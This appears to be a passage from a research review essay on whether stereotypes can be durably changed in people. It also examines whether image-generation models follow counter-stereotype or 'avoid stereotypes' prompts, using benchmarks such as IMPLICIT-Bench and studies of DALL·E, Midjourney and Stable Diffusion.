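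*Social Group Discovery, Structure, and Stereotype Updating* (Martinez, Krasner and colleagues, 2025) reports seven experiments in which participants learned the political opinions of several people, one of whom disagreed with the rest to varying degrees. Participants tended to see this person as part of a subgroup within the larger group at 25 percent disagreement, but as an outsider at 50 percent or more. The researchers' model therefore predicts that a moderately unusual person will change a stereotype most, since a very ordinary one adds little information and a very unusual one is no longer seen as a member of the group.

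The experiments consistently supported the prediction about who counts as a member, but the evidence on what participants then believed about the rest of the group is weaker. Participants' stated confidence followed the predicted pattern in only two experiments. A measure the researchers devised afterward, based on how alike the other members seemed, followed it in most of the experiments.

Subtyping could explain much of what the exemplar experiments found, including why people's stated racial attitudes hardly changed. Oprah Winfrey and Martin Luther King Jr. are easy to regard as exceptional. But subtyping doesn't easily explain why effects appear at once and then disappear. The heroic rescuer is about as extreme as an exemplar can be, yet his story had the largest immediate effect of any real intervention. Perhaps a vivid exemplar dominates people's responses for a few minutes, before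 they have any reason to decide whether he is typical. The classic subtyping experiments can't test that, because participants mostly judged the group right after seeing the evidence.

### Surroundings that stay the same

In 2017, Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg proposed that implicit bias reflects situations more than individuals. They called this the "bias of crowds". A person's score on an implicit bias test depends on which associations come to mind, partly because of what the person has recently seen and heard. One person's score varies a lot from day to day, but the average for a city or a university is stable because the people there share surroundings that change little.

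If this account is right, the effect of a brief intervention should fade. An exemplar changes what comes to mind for a few minutes, and then the participant goes back to the same campus, news and neighborhood.

In *Stability and Change in Implicit Bias* (2019), Vuletich and Payne tested the idea on data from the larger of the 2016 durability studies, which covered 4,842 students at what they counted as 18 campuses. If people have a fixed level of bias that an intervention temporarily disturbs, each student should return to about the same score as before. But individual students' earlier and later scores had a correlation of only 0.25, while the correlation for campus averages was 0.72. When the researchers randomly assigned students to imaginary campuses, the correlation for averages fell to about the level for individuals, so averaging alone hadn't produced the higher correlation.

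Paul Connor and Ellen Evers objected in 2020 that a noisy measure of individual attitudes would give the same results. Random errors cancel out in a large group, so a campus average can be very stable even if each student's score is unreliable. The results would then only require that slightly more biased people be more common at some campuses than at others. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) replied in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* that they had always said averaging removes noise, and they agreed that people differ as well as places.

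If the 18 campuses were equal in size, each would have about 270 students in the study. By a rough calculation, differences between campuses would then need to account for only about 0.6 percent of the variation in individual scores to produce a correlation of 0.72. Campus averages can therefore be very reliable even when knowing a person's campus barely helps predict that person's score.

Connor and Evers made a similar point with days of the week. Implicit bias scores on a public testing website were slightly higher on Sundays and lowest on Fridays, and the daily averages were stable (r = 0.95). They thought it would be absurd to conclude from this that implicit bias is a property of weekdays. Payne and colleagues replied that such a pattern could matter if discrimination also rose on Sundays, even if the difference for any one person was small.

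The two sides agree on most of the statistics but disagree about what the averages mean. Payne and colleagues point out that a region's average bias is associated with police use of force and health disparities, and that counties with a larger enslaved population in 1860 have higher average bias today. These findings suggest that the averages reflect real differences between places, but they don't show that surroundings cause the bias, because people with similar attitudes may also live in the same places. Moving people at random would test this much better than comparing campuses.

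The low correlation for individuals is also ambiguous, since it could mean that bias changes with the situation or that the test is unreliable. Payne argues for the first, as reported in Replication Index's *Racial Bias as a Trait* (2019), because scores on different parts of a single test correlate more strongly than scores on two tests taken on different days. You would expect this if people have a real but temporary level of bias. The same post quotes Brian Nosek, a leading researcher on the test, on how much of the instability is real and how much is error: "Surely it is some of both, but we don't know how much".

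Whichever side is right, the 2019 reanalysis shows that average bias returned to its earlier level without each person returning to a stable underlying level of their own.

Long-term trends fit the idea that surroundings matter. In *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (2022), Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji analyzed more than 7.1 million tests taken by American visitors to the Project Implicit website. Average implicit racial bias in these tests fell by 26 percent between 2007 and 2020. The visitors chose to take the tests, though, and the data don't show which changes in American life caused the decline.

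### A score that moves more than the association

Some interventions may also never have changed the association much. A person's IAT score can fall while the association stays the same if they deliberately fake their responses, become more careful, or get better at stopping a wrong response before pressing the key.

Psychologists try to separate these processes by fitting a model to people's errors. A widely used one, the quadruple process model, has four parameters:

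- A is the probability that the stereotypical association comes to mind.
- D is the probability that the person works out the correct key.
- O is the probability of overcoming the association when it conflicts with the correct key.
- G is the probability of guessing the correct key when nothing else decides the response.

When the association favors the correct key, the probability of a correct response is

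A + (1 − A)D + (1 − A)(1 − D)G

When it favors the wrong key, the probability is

A·D·O + (1 − A)D + (1 − A)(1 − D)G

In the second case, someone who has the association in mind answers correctly only by both working out the right key and overcoming the association. Here is a made-up example with D at 0.85 and G at 0.5:

| | A | O | Errors when the association helps | Errors when it hurts | Gap |
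|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10 | 0.80 | 6.8% | 10.0% | 3.2 points |
| Weaker association | 0.05 | 0.80 | 7.1% | 8.7% | 1.6 points |
| Better control | 0.10 | 1.00 | 6.8% | 8.3% | 1.5 points |

The gap halves in both cases, but the association weakens only in the first. In the second, it comes to mind as often as before, but the person always overcomes it. If that extra control came from an instruction or a burst of effort, it would probably disappear once the session ended.

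In 2021, Jimmy Calanchini, Calvin Lai and Karl Christoph Klauer used this kind of process modeling to examine what the interventions from the contest and its follow-up had changed. The approach is limited because parameters such as A depend on the model's assumptions, and because the model uses errors, whereas the usual IAT score depends mostly on speed. Someone who fakes the test by slowing down without making mistakes could change the score a lot but barely affect the pattern of errors.

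### Rejecting a stereotype and affirming the opposite

How people respond to a stereotype during training may also affect whether it weakens. Kerry Kawakami's "just say no" training, described earlier, combined two exercises, rejecting stereotypical pairings and accepting counterstereotypical ones.

Kawakami's training had people answer "yes" to pairings that contradicted a stereotype and "no" to pairings that matched it. In 2008, Gawronski and colleagues tested the two kinds of practice separately, in different groups. Practicing "yes" weakened automatic stereotyping. Practicing "no" didn't, and even seemed to strengthen it. A plausible reason is that people have to think of the stereotypical pairing to reject it, so they rehearse the association they are trying to weaken. If so, the benefit of Kawakami's training probably came from the "yes" answers.

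Later work suggests that how people reject a stereotype matters. In 2018, India Johnson, Brandon Kopp and Richard Petty asked participants to think "that's wrong!" in response to stereotypical pairings. This reduced automatic bias more than a plain "no" did, especially among people motivated to control their prejudice. Rejecting a stereotype may therefore help if people mean it, though affirming an alternative also gives them something else to think.

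Trying not to think about a stereotype can also backfire. In 1994, Neil Macrae and colleagues showed students a photograph of a skinhead and asked them to write about a typical day in his life. Half were told to avoid stereotypes, and they wrote less stereotypical stories. But when all the students wrote about a second skinhead without that instruction, those who had suppressed the stereotype wrote the more stereotypical stories. In another experiment, students who had suppressed the stereotype sat farther from a chair they thought belonged to the skinhead.

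The usual explanation is that people who suppress a thought have to keep checking for it, so it comes back easily when they stop suppressing it. This would be worse than ordinary fading, because the stereotype would end up stronger than before.

The rebound doesn't happen reliably, and the original samples were small. In 1998, Margo Monteith and colleagues found no rebound of stereotypes about gay men among people low in prejudice, perhaps because they have other responses ready or more practice at suppression. A 2001 meta-analysis by Jonathan Abramowitz and colleagues found a small to moderate rebound when people suppress thoughts of any kind, but most of those experiments didn't involve stereotypes. Telling people to avoid a stereotype therefore risks a rebound, and its size probably depends on who they are and what they think about instead.

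### What would make a change last?

If context is the problem, it may help people to meet counterstereotypic exemplars in several places. Research on fear offers some support for this. When therapists gradually expose patients to something they fear, the fear is less likely to return if the sessions take place in several settings, although at least one study found no such advantage. Gawronski and colleagues suspect that further examples elsewhere may come too late once a memory has become firmly attached to one setting, but they hadn't tested this.

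If subtyping is the problem, many fairly ordinary members of a group who each contradict the stereotype a little should work better than a few celebrities, because none of them is easy to dismiss. This is compatible with the finding from the context research that a single extreme fact about a man changed people's responses to him in every setting, since that fact only had to change their view of him. Subtyping affects whether people generalize from one person to a whole group, and they can more easily treat an extreme person as an exception.

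If the bias-of-crowds account is right, the most promising approach is to change what people encounter every day and maintain that change. The measurement explanation is a reason to test for change with several measures, including behavior, and to do so after any instruction to think differently has ended, but it doesn't favor a particular treatment.

The women's college study in the previous section fits several of these recommendations, so its encouraging result can't show which explanation is right. A better study would randomly assign people to see a few extraordinary exemplars or many ordinary ones, in one setting or several, then test them a week later in both familiar and unfamiliar places.

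## Do image models draw a counter-stereotype when the prompt names it?

Image models often draw a counter-stereotype when the prompt names it, but they follow such requests much less reliably than requests that match the stereotype. In the most careful test so far, Qwen-Image drew the attribute that contradicted the stereotype in about half of its pictures. Even when a model draws the requested kind of person, the stereotype sometimes appears elsewhere in the picture, such as in what the person is doing.

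### Early demonstrations

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, found that Stable Diffusion, an early open model, drew dark-skinned faces for "a poor person". When they asked for "a white poor person", most of the pictures still showed darker skin, with a few features such as blue eyes added. Many of the pictures of "a white terrorist" had the long beards that Americans stereotypically associate with Middle Eastern men.

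Bianchi and colleagues also asked for an African man with his "fancy house", and then with his "mansion", and both times got a simple or broken-down building. When they asked for "a wealthy African man and his house", the man wore a suit, but the house was still simple or broken-down. A Google image search for an African man and his mansion found a suitable photograph, so a complete lack of such pictures online doesn't explain the failure.

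OpenAI's DALL·E had similar trouble despite some safeguards against stereotypes. When prompted for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", it drew a visibly disabled person listening to somebody else who was apparently in charge. When "blonde" replaced "disabled" in the prompt, it drew the woman leading the meeting.

Bianchi and colleagues chose striking examples to draw attention to the issue. In their main text, they describe the results of these requests with words like "most" and "many" rather than counts, so the examples show that such failures happened but not how often.

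In a second demonstration, described in a 2023 comment in *The Lancet Global Health*, Arsenii Alenichev, Patricia Kingori and Koen Peeters Grietens used the commercial generator Midjourney 5.1 to try to reverse the familiar image of a white doctor saving African children. According to the Ethox Centre at Oxford, one of their prompts was "Black African doctor is helping poor and sick White children, photojournalism". The resulting picture showed a white doctor helping Black children.

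That complete reversal was unusual. According to Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs treating white* (2023), an NPR story, Alenichev estimated that the doctor was white in 22 of more than 350 pictures. Midjourney therefore drew a Black doctor as requested more than nine times in ten, but it almost never drew the children as white. Institute of Tropical Medicine's *Perpetuating Prejudice*, a press release from Peeters Grietens's employer, goes further and states that the patients had dark skin in all of more than 300 attempts. The team also requested images of traditional African healers helping white children. Of 152 results, 25 showed white men in beads and boldly printed clothes, and only one showed a Black healer with a white child.

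Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and suffering white children separately, but it failed when the team asked for both in one picture. This could be because the combination contradicts a stereotype, but early image models might also have had difficulty with any request that gave different attributes to two groups of people. A request for white doctors treating Black children would have helped to separate these explanations, and NPR's account doesn't include one. Alenichev told NPR that he wasn't designing a rigorous study.

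Alenichev eventually got the requested scene with a complex prompt, according to Sadki's (2026) account of a panel discussion called *Artificial intelligence, real racism*. As Alenichev generated further versions of the image, the doctor became white and the children became Black again.

### How IMPLICIT-Bench compares requests

Dai and colleagues released IMPLICIT-Bench in September 2026. Each of its 1,831 triplets has a neutral, a stereotype and an anti-stereotype prompt for the same scene, a comparison that the early demonstrations lacked. If a model follows the stereotype prompt but not the anti-stereotype one, it can't have failed because the scene was too hard to draw.

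Dai and colleagues built the triplets in five steps:

1. They took 5,737 pairs of sentences from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections that researchers use to test language models for bias. One pair reads "Jerome was very fast and athletic" and "Tom was very fast and athletic".
2. A language model worked out the contrast behind each pair. Jerome and Tom, for example, became "Black person" and "White person". This gave 4,705 contrasts.
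3. The same language model wrote three prompts for each contrast.
4. Qwen-Image drew every prompt from three random seeds, making nine pictures per contrast.
5. Two vision-language models, which are AI models that can answer questions about pictures, rated each picture from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed the stereotype. Dai and colleagues kept the contrasts where the neutral pictures leaned toward the stereotype.

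They measured the lean as

|n − a| − |n − s|

where n, a and s are the ratings of the neutral, anti-stereotype and stereotype pictures. If these are 4, 1 and 5, the lean is 3 − 1 = 2, because the neutral picture is much closer to the stereotypical one. A contrast stayed in the benchmark if its average lean over the three seeds was positive according to at least one of the two judges. About 39 percent of the contrasts passed.

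Some of the selected contrasts passed by luck. When Dai and colleagues drew 300 of them again from new seeds, 61 percent leaned toward the stereotype, compared with 9 percent of 300 rejected ones. So most of the defaults were real, though weaker than they first looked. Twelve volunteers also checked 100 triplets, and in 76 percent of their judgments they agreed that the association was a real stereotype in society.

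A judge checked whether each request succeeded by looking at the picture and choosing which of the two attributes it showed, or "neither". The attributes were listed in random order, and the judge wasn't told which one the prompt had asked for.

### How often the requests succeeded

With neutral prompts, 52.5 percent of Qwen-Image's pictures showed the stereotype and 5.4 percent showed its opposite. The model drew the stereotype 72.0 percent of the time when asked for it, and the opposite 48.1 percent of the time when asked for that. It failed on the woman mover from the start of this report, drawing a man in every picture that Dai and colleagues sampled.

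The gap between the two kinds of request depended on how strong the default was. The table groups the triplets by how many of their three neutral pictures showed the stereotype. It also gives results for Stable Diffusion 3, a later version of the model that Bianchi and colleagues used.

| Model | Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Triplets | Stereotype request succeeded | Anti-stereotype request succeeded | Anti-stereotype request produced the stereotype |
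|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | None | 667 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-Image | One or two | 398 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-Image | All three | 765 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | None | 788 | 26.7% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | One or two | 414 | 76.5% | 37.2% | 22.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | All three | 614 | 96.4% | 37.8% | 47.6% |

Stable Diffusion 3 drew the stereotype more often than the requested anti-stereotype in cases where its default tendency to draw the stereotype was strongest.

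In the table, anti-stereotype requests succeeded least often where there was no default, so they did not fail more often as the default got stronger. The gap grew because requests for the stereotype became almost certain to succeed, which isn't surprising, since the model was already drawing the stereotype without being asked.

However, the group without a default includes many contrasts that are hard to show in a picture, such as a "smart" versus a "dumb" chess player. Most failed anti-stereotype pictures in this group showed neither attribute. A fairer comparison leaves out all pictures that showed neither attribute and measures how often the rest matched the prompt. For Qwen-Image, this share falls from 93 percent without a default to 81 percent with a moderate one and 63 percent with the strongest. For Stable Diffusion 3, it falls from 87 to 62 to 44 percent. By this measure, a stronger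 default goes with more pictures that show the opposite of what the prompt requested.

The pattern held with a different judge and with new seeds. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the success rates in Qwen-Image's strongest group were 97.0 and 59.4 percent. With three new seeds and the 300 selected triplets, the gap in that group was 46 points, about the same as the original 44.

A more serious worry is that the two attributes in a triplet may not be equally easy to draw. One triplet contrasts a Christian serving meals at a charity event with an atheist doing the same. A Christian can wear a cross, but it's hard to think of an equivalent for an atheist. Dai and colleagues flagged four types of contrast that pictures rarely show clearly: socioeconomic status, disability, sexual orientation and nationality. Leaving these out barely changed the results, and anti-stereotype requests in the strongest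 group succeeded 54.2 percent of the time. But the remaining triplets still included religion and the chess players. Limiting the analysis to contrasts that are easy to see on both sides, such as men and women, would better test how much this matters.

The neutral scenes may also favor one attribute. In a sample of 300 candidate contrasts, a language model judged that only 37 percent of the scenes contained no hint of either attribute. When a scene hints at the stereotype, an anti-stereotype request conflicts with the rest of the prompt as well as with the model's default.

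Dai and colleagues chose the scenes for their bias, so the 48.1 percent success rate doesn't measure how often Qwen-Image follows anti-stereotype requests in general. Among 300 rejected contrasts, which mostly had no stereotyped default, requests for the stereotype and for its opposite succeeded at similar rates on new seeds (45.2 and 53.5 percent). Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that the link with the default is only a correlation.

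### Letting software supply the counter-stereotype

Most people who type "a mover helping with relocation" won't think to mention gender, so Dai and colleagues tested two ways for software to correct Qwen-Image's gender default for them.

The first was prompt rewriting by a language model. The second, embedding steering, leaves the words alone and changes the numbers that the text encoder produces from them. It encodes a stereotypical text and an anti-stereotypical one, subtracts the first result from the second, and adds the difference to the encoded prompt:

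e + α(Enc(anti-stereotype text) − Enc(stereotype text))

Here e is the encoded neutral prompt and α, which was 2 in the main tests, sets the strength. For the mover, the two texts could be "man" and "woman", or the two explicit prompts from the triplet.

A model can easily avoid a stereotype by drawing something else entirely, so pictures that no longer matched the neutral prompt scored 0. Matching pictures scored 100 × (1 − b/5), where b is the picture's stereotype rating from 0 to 5, so a rating of 2 gave a score of 60. Without any intervention, Qwen-Image averaged 27.4.

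The results depended almost entirely on whether the software knew which stereotype to correct:

| Information given to the software | Change with rewriting | Change with the best steering method |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | Not tested |
| The prompt's own stereotype | +8.6 | +9.5 |
| The closest match in the benchmark's collection | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| The closest match, with the prompt's own stereotype removed | −1.2 | −1.7 |

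In the third row, the software had to search for the relevant stereotype, and it found the right one for 40 percent of prompts. In the last row, it could find only stereotypes that belonged to other prompts, and no method improved on the unmodified model. The stereotypes it found often concerned the same kind of person but a different contrast. For an army commander, the relevant contrast was between "intimidating" and "kind and compassionate", but the search returned "smartly dressed" and "scruffy appearance".

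Information about one stereotype was of little use for another. It made the pictures somewhat less stereotypical, but too many of them stopped matching the prompt. A company using this approach would need a good way to anticipate the stereotype behind each new request, including stereotypes that nobody has written down.

The stereotype rating can be misleading on its own. A steering method that used longer descriptions written by a language model cut the average rating from 3.39 to 1.01, the largest reduction of all, but only 23 percent of its pictures still matched the prompt. For the mover, the stereotypical description had a strong man lifting heavy boxes, while the counter-stereotypical one had a confident woman in a hard hat directing a team of movers. The language model had changed the mover's job as well as the gender.

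Even the successful methods look weaker when an independent model scores the pictures. Qwen3-VL both rewrote the prompts and scored the pictures. Dai and colleagues had another model, InternVL3, rescore the pictures for 297 of the triplets. Its scores also showed that correcting the prompt's own stereotype made the pictures less stereotypical, but they showed no significant improvement in the combined score for any of the four methods checked.

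This isn't conclusive, because InternVL3 seems to be a worse judge. Its ratings correlated at 0.46 with the human volunteers' ratings, compared with 0.76 for Qwen3-VL. It also gave the stereotype and anti-stereotype pictures the same rating in 39 percent of cases. The reduction in stereotyping is probably real, but it's less clear whether the reduction makes up for the pictures that no longer match the prompt.

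### Closed models

Dai and colleagues tested anti-stereotype requests only on the open models Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3. They gave two closed models, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, only the neutral prompts. The closed models' pictures were about as stereotypical as the open models', with average ratings of 3.49 for GPT Image 2 and 3.16 for Gemini, against 3.39 for Qwen-Image. Gemini returned no picture for 21 percent of the prompts, mostly ones about race, religion and professions, so its average covers a different set.

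GPT Image 2's pictures matched the neutral prompt 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent for Qwen-Image. Neutral prompts include nothing that conflicts with a model's default, so these rates don't show whether GPT Image 2 is also better at following anti-stereotype prompts, though it may be.

There doesn't seem to be a comparable 2026 test of anti-stereotype requests on closed models. Recent audits have mostly measured what models draw by default. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), for example, compared Gemini Flash 2.5 Image with GPT Image 1.5 on four prompts that didn't specify gender. Gemini drew mostly women, and men made up less than 15 percent of the people for every prompt. GPT drew mostly men overall, though the word "someone" tended to produce women. A request for a woman would therefore go against GPT's overall default but match Gemini's, even if the same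 social stereotype applied to both. A test of anti-stereotype requests has to measure each model's default first.

Newer models also don't necessarily have weaker defaults. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. On average, the models underrepresented women by 20 to 46 percentage points relative to American workforce statistics. Men make up about 52 percent of scientists in those statistics, but 82 to 99 percent of the scientists in the pictures. In a small comparison on five occupations, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 was only slightly less biased.

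### Stereotypes in the rest of the picture

A residual stereotype is stereotyped content that remains in a person's pose, setting, clothing or role after the model has drawn the requested attribute. IMPLICIT-Bench's success rates can miss it. If the prompt asks for a woman mover and the picture shows a woman watching men carry boxes, a judge choosing only between "man" and "woman" may well count the picture as a success.

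*Pixels of Prejudice* (Elhosary, 2025), a study of how DALL·E 3 illustrates the news, has the most detailed examples. In August 2024, Elhosary gave the model 300 prompts on seven topics, including poverty, migration and terrorism, and asked for four pictures each time. Elhosary planned 70 of the prompts in advance and wrote the other 230, the counter-prompts, after seeing a stereotype in earlier pictures. Most counter-prompts tried to counter the stereotype, while some explored how the pictures changed with a different region or group.

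Given the prompt "refugee women fleeing in a small boat", DALL·E 3 drew the women sitting passively while men rowed. When the prompt specified men, the pictures showed them steering the boat. DALL·E 3 included women as requested, but the prompt didn't specify who should row, and the model filled in the rest of the scene with another gender stereotype.

Similar problems appeared in clothing and setting. When Elhosary asked for Western terrorists, the people looked Western but some still wore a black-and-white keffiyeh, a scarf associated with Arab countries. In pictures of surgery in Africa, some medical staff wore traditional dress instead of protective clothing. A prompt for a shopper usually produced a man in a shopping mall, and adding "African" moved the scene to a traditional rural street.

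Correcting one part of a picture can also change another, including the apparent race of the people in it. When asked for a poor family in a food line, DALL·E 3 first drew dark-skinned people in tattered clothes. When Elhosary added the word "hopeful" to the prompt, it drew a well-groomed family with lighter skin and blue eyes.

Elhosary's study doesn't show how common residual stereotypes are. Of its 1,200 pictures, 392 fully matched the prompt, 632 partly matched and 176 didn't match. But these figures combine neutral prompts, prompts that deliberately introduced a particular angle, and counter-prompts, so they aren't a success rate for counter-prompts. Elhosary acknowledges that the design didn't allow a systematic comparison between counter-prompts and neutral ones. The four pictures for each prompt were also nearly identical, so the study has closer to 300 independent observations than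 1,200.

Artists have had the same kind of problem with Stable Diffusion 3. In *Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, by de Groote and Riccio, ten artists tried to create pictures of people or places that they expected the model to stereotype. One asked for a female AI researcher and kept getting white women. When she specified that the researcher was Japanese, she got a Japanese woman, but it was now dark outside the office. The artist took this as a reference to Japanese overwork.

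Another artist described a tired café owner in Turin and changed only the woman's background. The blonde owners often smiled and posed even though they were meant to be tired, while the Gambian and Latin American owners looked serious and busy. De Groote and Riccio call these "secondary biases" because they appeared when the artists tried to correct an earlier bias. Each artist could generate at most ten pictures, so some of these differences may be chance. The dark window could easily have come from the random seed. Running the same prompts with many seeds, with and without the word "Japanese", would show whether the word makes the office darker.

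### The work of prompting again

Users can often get the picture they want by making extra attempts. If each picture had an independent 54 percent chance of showing the requested attribute, as in Qwen-Image's strongest group, a user would need about two attempts on average, which isn't much of a burden.

Some prompts fail repeatedly. Qwen-Image never drew the woman mover in the pictures Dai and colleagues sampled, and DALL·E 3 produced almost the same picture four times in a row. Repeating the same prompt is unlikely to help in such cases, so the user has to work out what to change.

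Elhosary sometimes needed four or five counter-prompts to remove a single bias. In the prompts about poverty, for example, "poor person" produced distressed Black men, "poor Western person" still produced distressed people, and "poor resilient Western person" produced only men. "Poor woman" produced distressed Black women, and "poor Western happy woman" produced exaggerated smiles. Elhosary was finally satisfied with the pictures for "poor Western resilient woman".

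Some details barely changed. Elhosary tried several times to get DALL·E 3 to draw hostages in the Gaza war without a gun, but the gun was at most pointed downward. The artists using Stable Diffusion 3 also had little success with phrases such as "no glasses". Naming an object to exclude it is closer to an avoidance instruction than to an anti-stereotype request.

The artists often succeeded by describing what they wanted indirectly. One wanted a realistic picture of a Japanese girl in a kimono, but the word "kimono" kept producing anime drawings. "Japanese traditional ethnic costume" gave a realistic picture, though the artist thought the girl looked Chinese or Vietnamese. Another artist wanted a picture of a clothed gay man. Placing him on a city street didn't work, and neither did adding "fully clothed", but placing him in the mountains in winter finally did.

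These users knew what was wrong with the pictures and had time to experiment. Elhosary points out that journalists often work under time pressure and may not look at a picture closely enough to notice a stereotype, let alone write five more prompts to remove it.

Supplying example images may also work better than describing the picture in words. Malik Afegbua, a Nigerian filmmaker, wanted to show elegant older Africans on a fashion runway. NPR reports that his prompts to Midjourney produced people who looked ragged and poor, even when he asked for an "elegant African man on the runway". He got the pictures he wanted after supplying about 40 images of his own, some edited in Photoshop, including photographs of his parents and of fashion shows.

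## Do general instructions to avoid or falsify stereotypes work?

General instructions to avoid stereotypes often change what image models draw, but they don't reliably make the pictures more balanced. In a 2025 test, one such instruction changed one model's CEOs from all men to all women, but left three models' nurses all female. Instructions work better when whoever writes them has already seen the stereotype and describes what to draw instead.

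### The puzzle pieces in pictures of autism

In *Visual Stereotypes of Autism Spectrum in DALL-E, Stable Diffusion, SDXL, and Midjourney*, Wodziński, Rządeczka and colleagues (2024) measured how image models portray autism, then tried to falsify their own findings with what they call directional prompting. They gave four models 53 prompts, such as a request for an autistic person at school, and collected 249 images. Raters checked each image for ten stereotypes: autistic people shown as children, white, male, isolated, nerdy, or sad or blank, plus puzzle pieces, the color blue, altered heads or brains, and medical themes. Many autistic people dislike the puzzle piece because it suggests that something is missing from them.

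Images from DALL·E 3 and SDXL (a larger version of Stable Diffusion) contained about three of the ten stereotypes on average, while those from Midjourney and the original Stable Diffusion contained nearly four. The images showed 220 males and 60 females.

The abstract states that the models kept producing stereotypes despite directional prompting, but the paper quotes only one directional prompt, number 53: "Visualize autism without using a puzzle theme." The researchers ran each prompt once per model, so this test produced roughly four results. They report that the models included puzzles anyway and print one example, but they don't count how many results had puzzles.

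This is weak evidence even about puzzles, and it has no bearing on whether a prompt could change the skin color, gender or age of the people in the pictures. The problem also may not be about stereotypes, since the prompt names the object it forbids and users have had similar trouble getting rid of glasses and guns. Asking the same models for a kitchen without a kettle would help test this. If they draw the kettle too, the problem is with exclusion in general.

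### DALL·E's text and DALL·E's pictures

DALL·E 3 returned text as well as pictures. For prompt 53, the text described an image that "moves beyond the traditional puzzle piece motif", but the puzzle was still in the picture. For some pictures of groups, the text described an alternative scene that would avoid stereotypes, but the scene still contained some.

Wodziński and colleagues compare this to the difference between background and reflective knowledge in people. Background knowledge consists of beliefs that people absorb and use without noticing, while reflective knowledge is what they would say if they thought about it. Someone can sincerely reject the idea that autism is a boys' condition and still imagine a boy when they hear the word "autism". The researchers base the comparison on Wodziński and Gołaska-Ciesielska's 2021 study of autism stereotypes in people.

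The resemblance is probably superficial. A person holds both kinds of knowledge in one mind and can see the puzzle piece they have just drawn. DALL·E 3 works with ChatGPT, a language model that rewrites the user's request before a separate image model draws it. ChatGPT may have written the sentence about moving beyond the puzzle to describe the picture it requested, without checking the picture that came back.

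This would be easy to test by giving the language model the finished picture and asking whether it contains a puzzle, though Wodziński and colleagues don't report trying this. If the model said yes, its false description came from not checking the picture, and we wouldn't need to suppose a hidden belief. Either way, reassuring text next to a picture isn't evidence of what the picture shows.

### Adding a moral principle to the prompt

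The first measured tests of general instructions came two years earlier. In *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022) added moral principles to neutral prompts. For example, they added "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender" to a request for a picture of a lawyer. They also added principles unrelated to gender, such as "if honesty is the best policy", which shouldn't have changed who appeared in the pictures.

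They measured gender balance by counting the men and women drawn for each profession, and then calculating

Σ|men − women| / Σ(men + women)

where each sum runs over the professions. A score of 0 means an even split in every profession, and 1 means that each profession had only men or only women. Nine pictures with seven men and two women would score 5/9, or 0.56. These are the scores for professions:

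| Principle added to the prompt | minDALL·E | DALL·E-mini | Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| All individuals can do the job irrespective of gender | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| All genders can do the job | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Honesty is the best policy | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Compassion is the basis of morality | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

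Software classified the people in the first three columns, and agreed with human raters about gender in 78 to 85 percent of cases.

The "irrespective of gender" wording improved the balance in all four columns. But the compassion principle improved it more than either gender principle for DALL·E-mini, and according to the human raters, the honesty principle improved it most for Stable Diffusion. The raters judged only images of police officers and doctors, and couldn't assign a gender when Stable Diffusion drew several people at once, so some of this is surely chance. Almost any extra words might also disturb a model's default a little. Either way, a better score after adding a moral principle doesn't show that the model responded to its meaning.

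The evidence is better for the phrase "irrespective of their gender". When Bansal and colleagues removed it from the longer prompts for DALL·E-mini, the images again showed mostly women wearing makeup and mostly male police officers. With the phrase included, the model drew men in makeup. The phrase could therefore reverse a default as well as weaken it, but the balance score can't detect a reversal because a set of nine men and a set of nine women both score 1.

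The clearest improvement came from adding a request about content, "from diverse cultures", to prompts about weddings. This lowered Stable Diffusion's score for Western versus non-Western scenes from 0.92 to 0.33. The principle about honesty left the score at 0.92, and the one about compassion lowered it to 0.82.

For professions, adding the gender principle also cut the average number of good Stable Diffusion pictures per prompt from 8.5 to 3. Bansal and colleagues say in their abstract that the interventions preserve image quality, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. They are more careful in their discussion of limitations, where they say they aren't arguing that such interventions are an effective way to reduce bias in practice. All three models are now very old.

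### "Avoid stereotypes" in five occupations

Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, tested a more typical instruction on newer models. They asked five models to depict a CEO, a nurse, a software engineer, a teacher and an athlete, first with a neutral prompt and then with instructions added. The longer prompt asked for a single person and continued: "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch; avoid stereotypes; realistic style." They generated ten pictures for each combination and had people label them.

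The table shows the percentage of women before and after the change of prompt.

| Model | CEO | Software engineer | Athlete | Nurse | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70 → 100 | 60 → 100 | 90 → 71 | 30 → 29 | 70 → 60 |
| Imagen 4 | 50 → 90 | 0 → 90 | 40 → 100 | 100 → 40 | 100 → 100 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56 → 33 | 0 → 43 | 40 → 22 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 100 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0 → 60 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
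| Grok-2 Image | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 10 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

The instruction mostly added women. In the three jobs stereotyped as male, the average share of men fell from 73 to 30 percent. In the two jobs stereotyped as female, the average share of women fell only from 89 to 83 percent, and almost all of that drop came from Imagen 4's images of nurses. A model that was avoiding stereotypes in general should have drawn many more male nurses and teachers.

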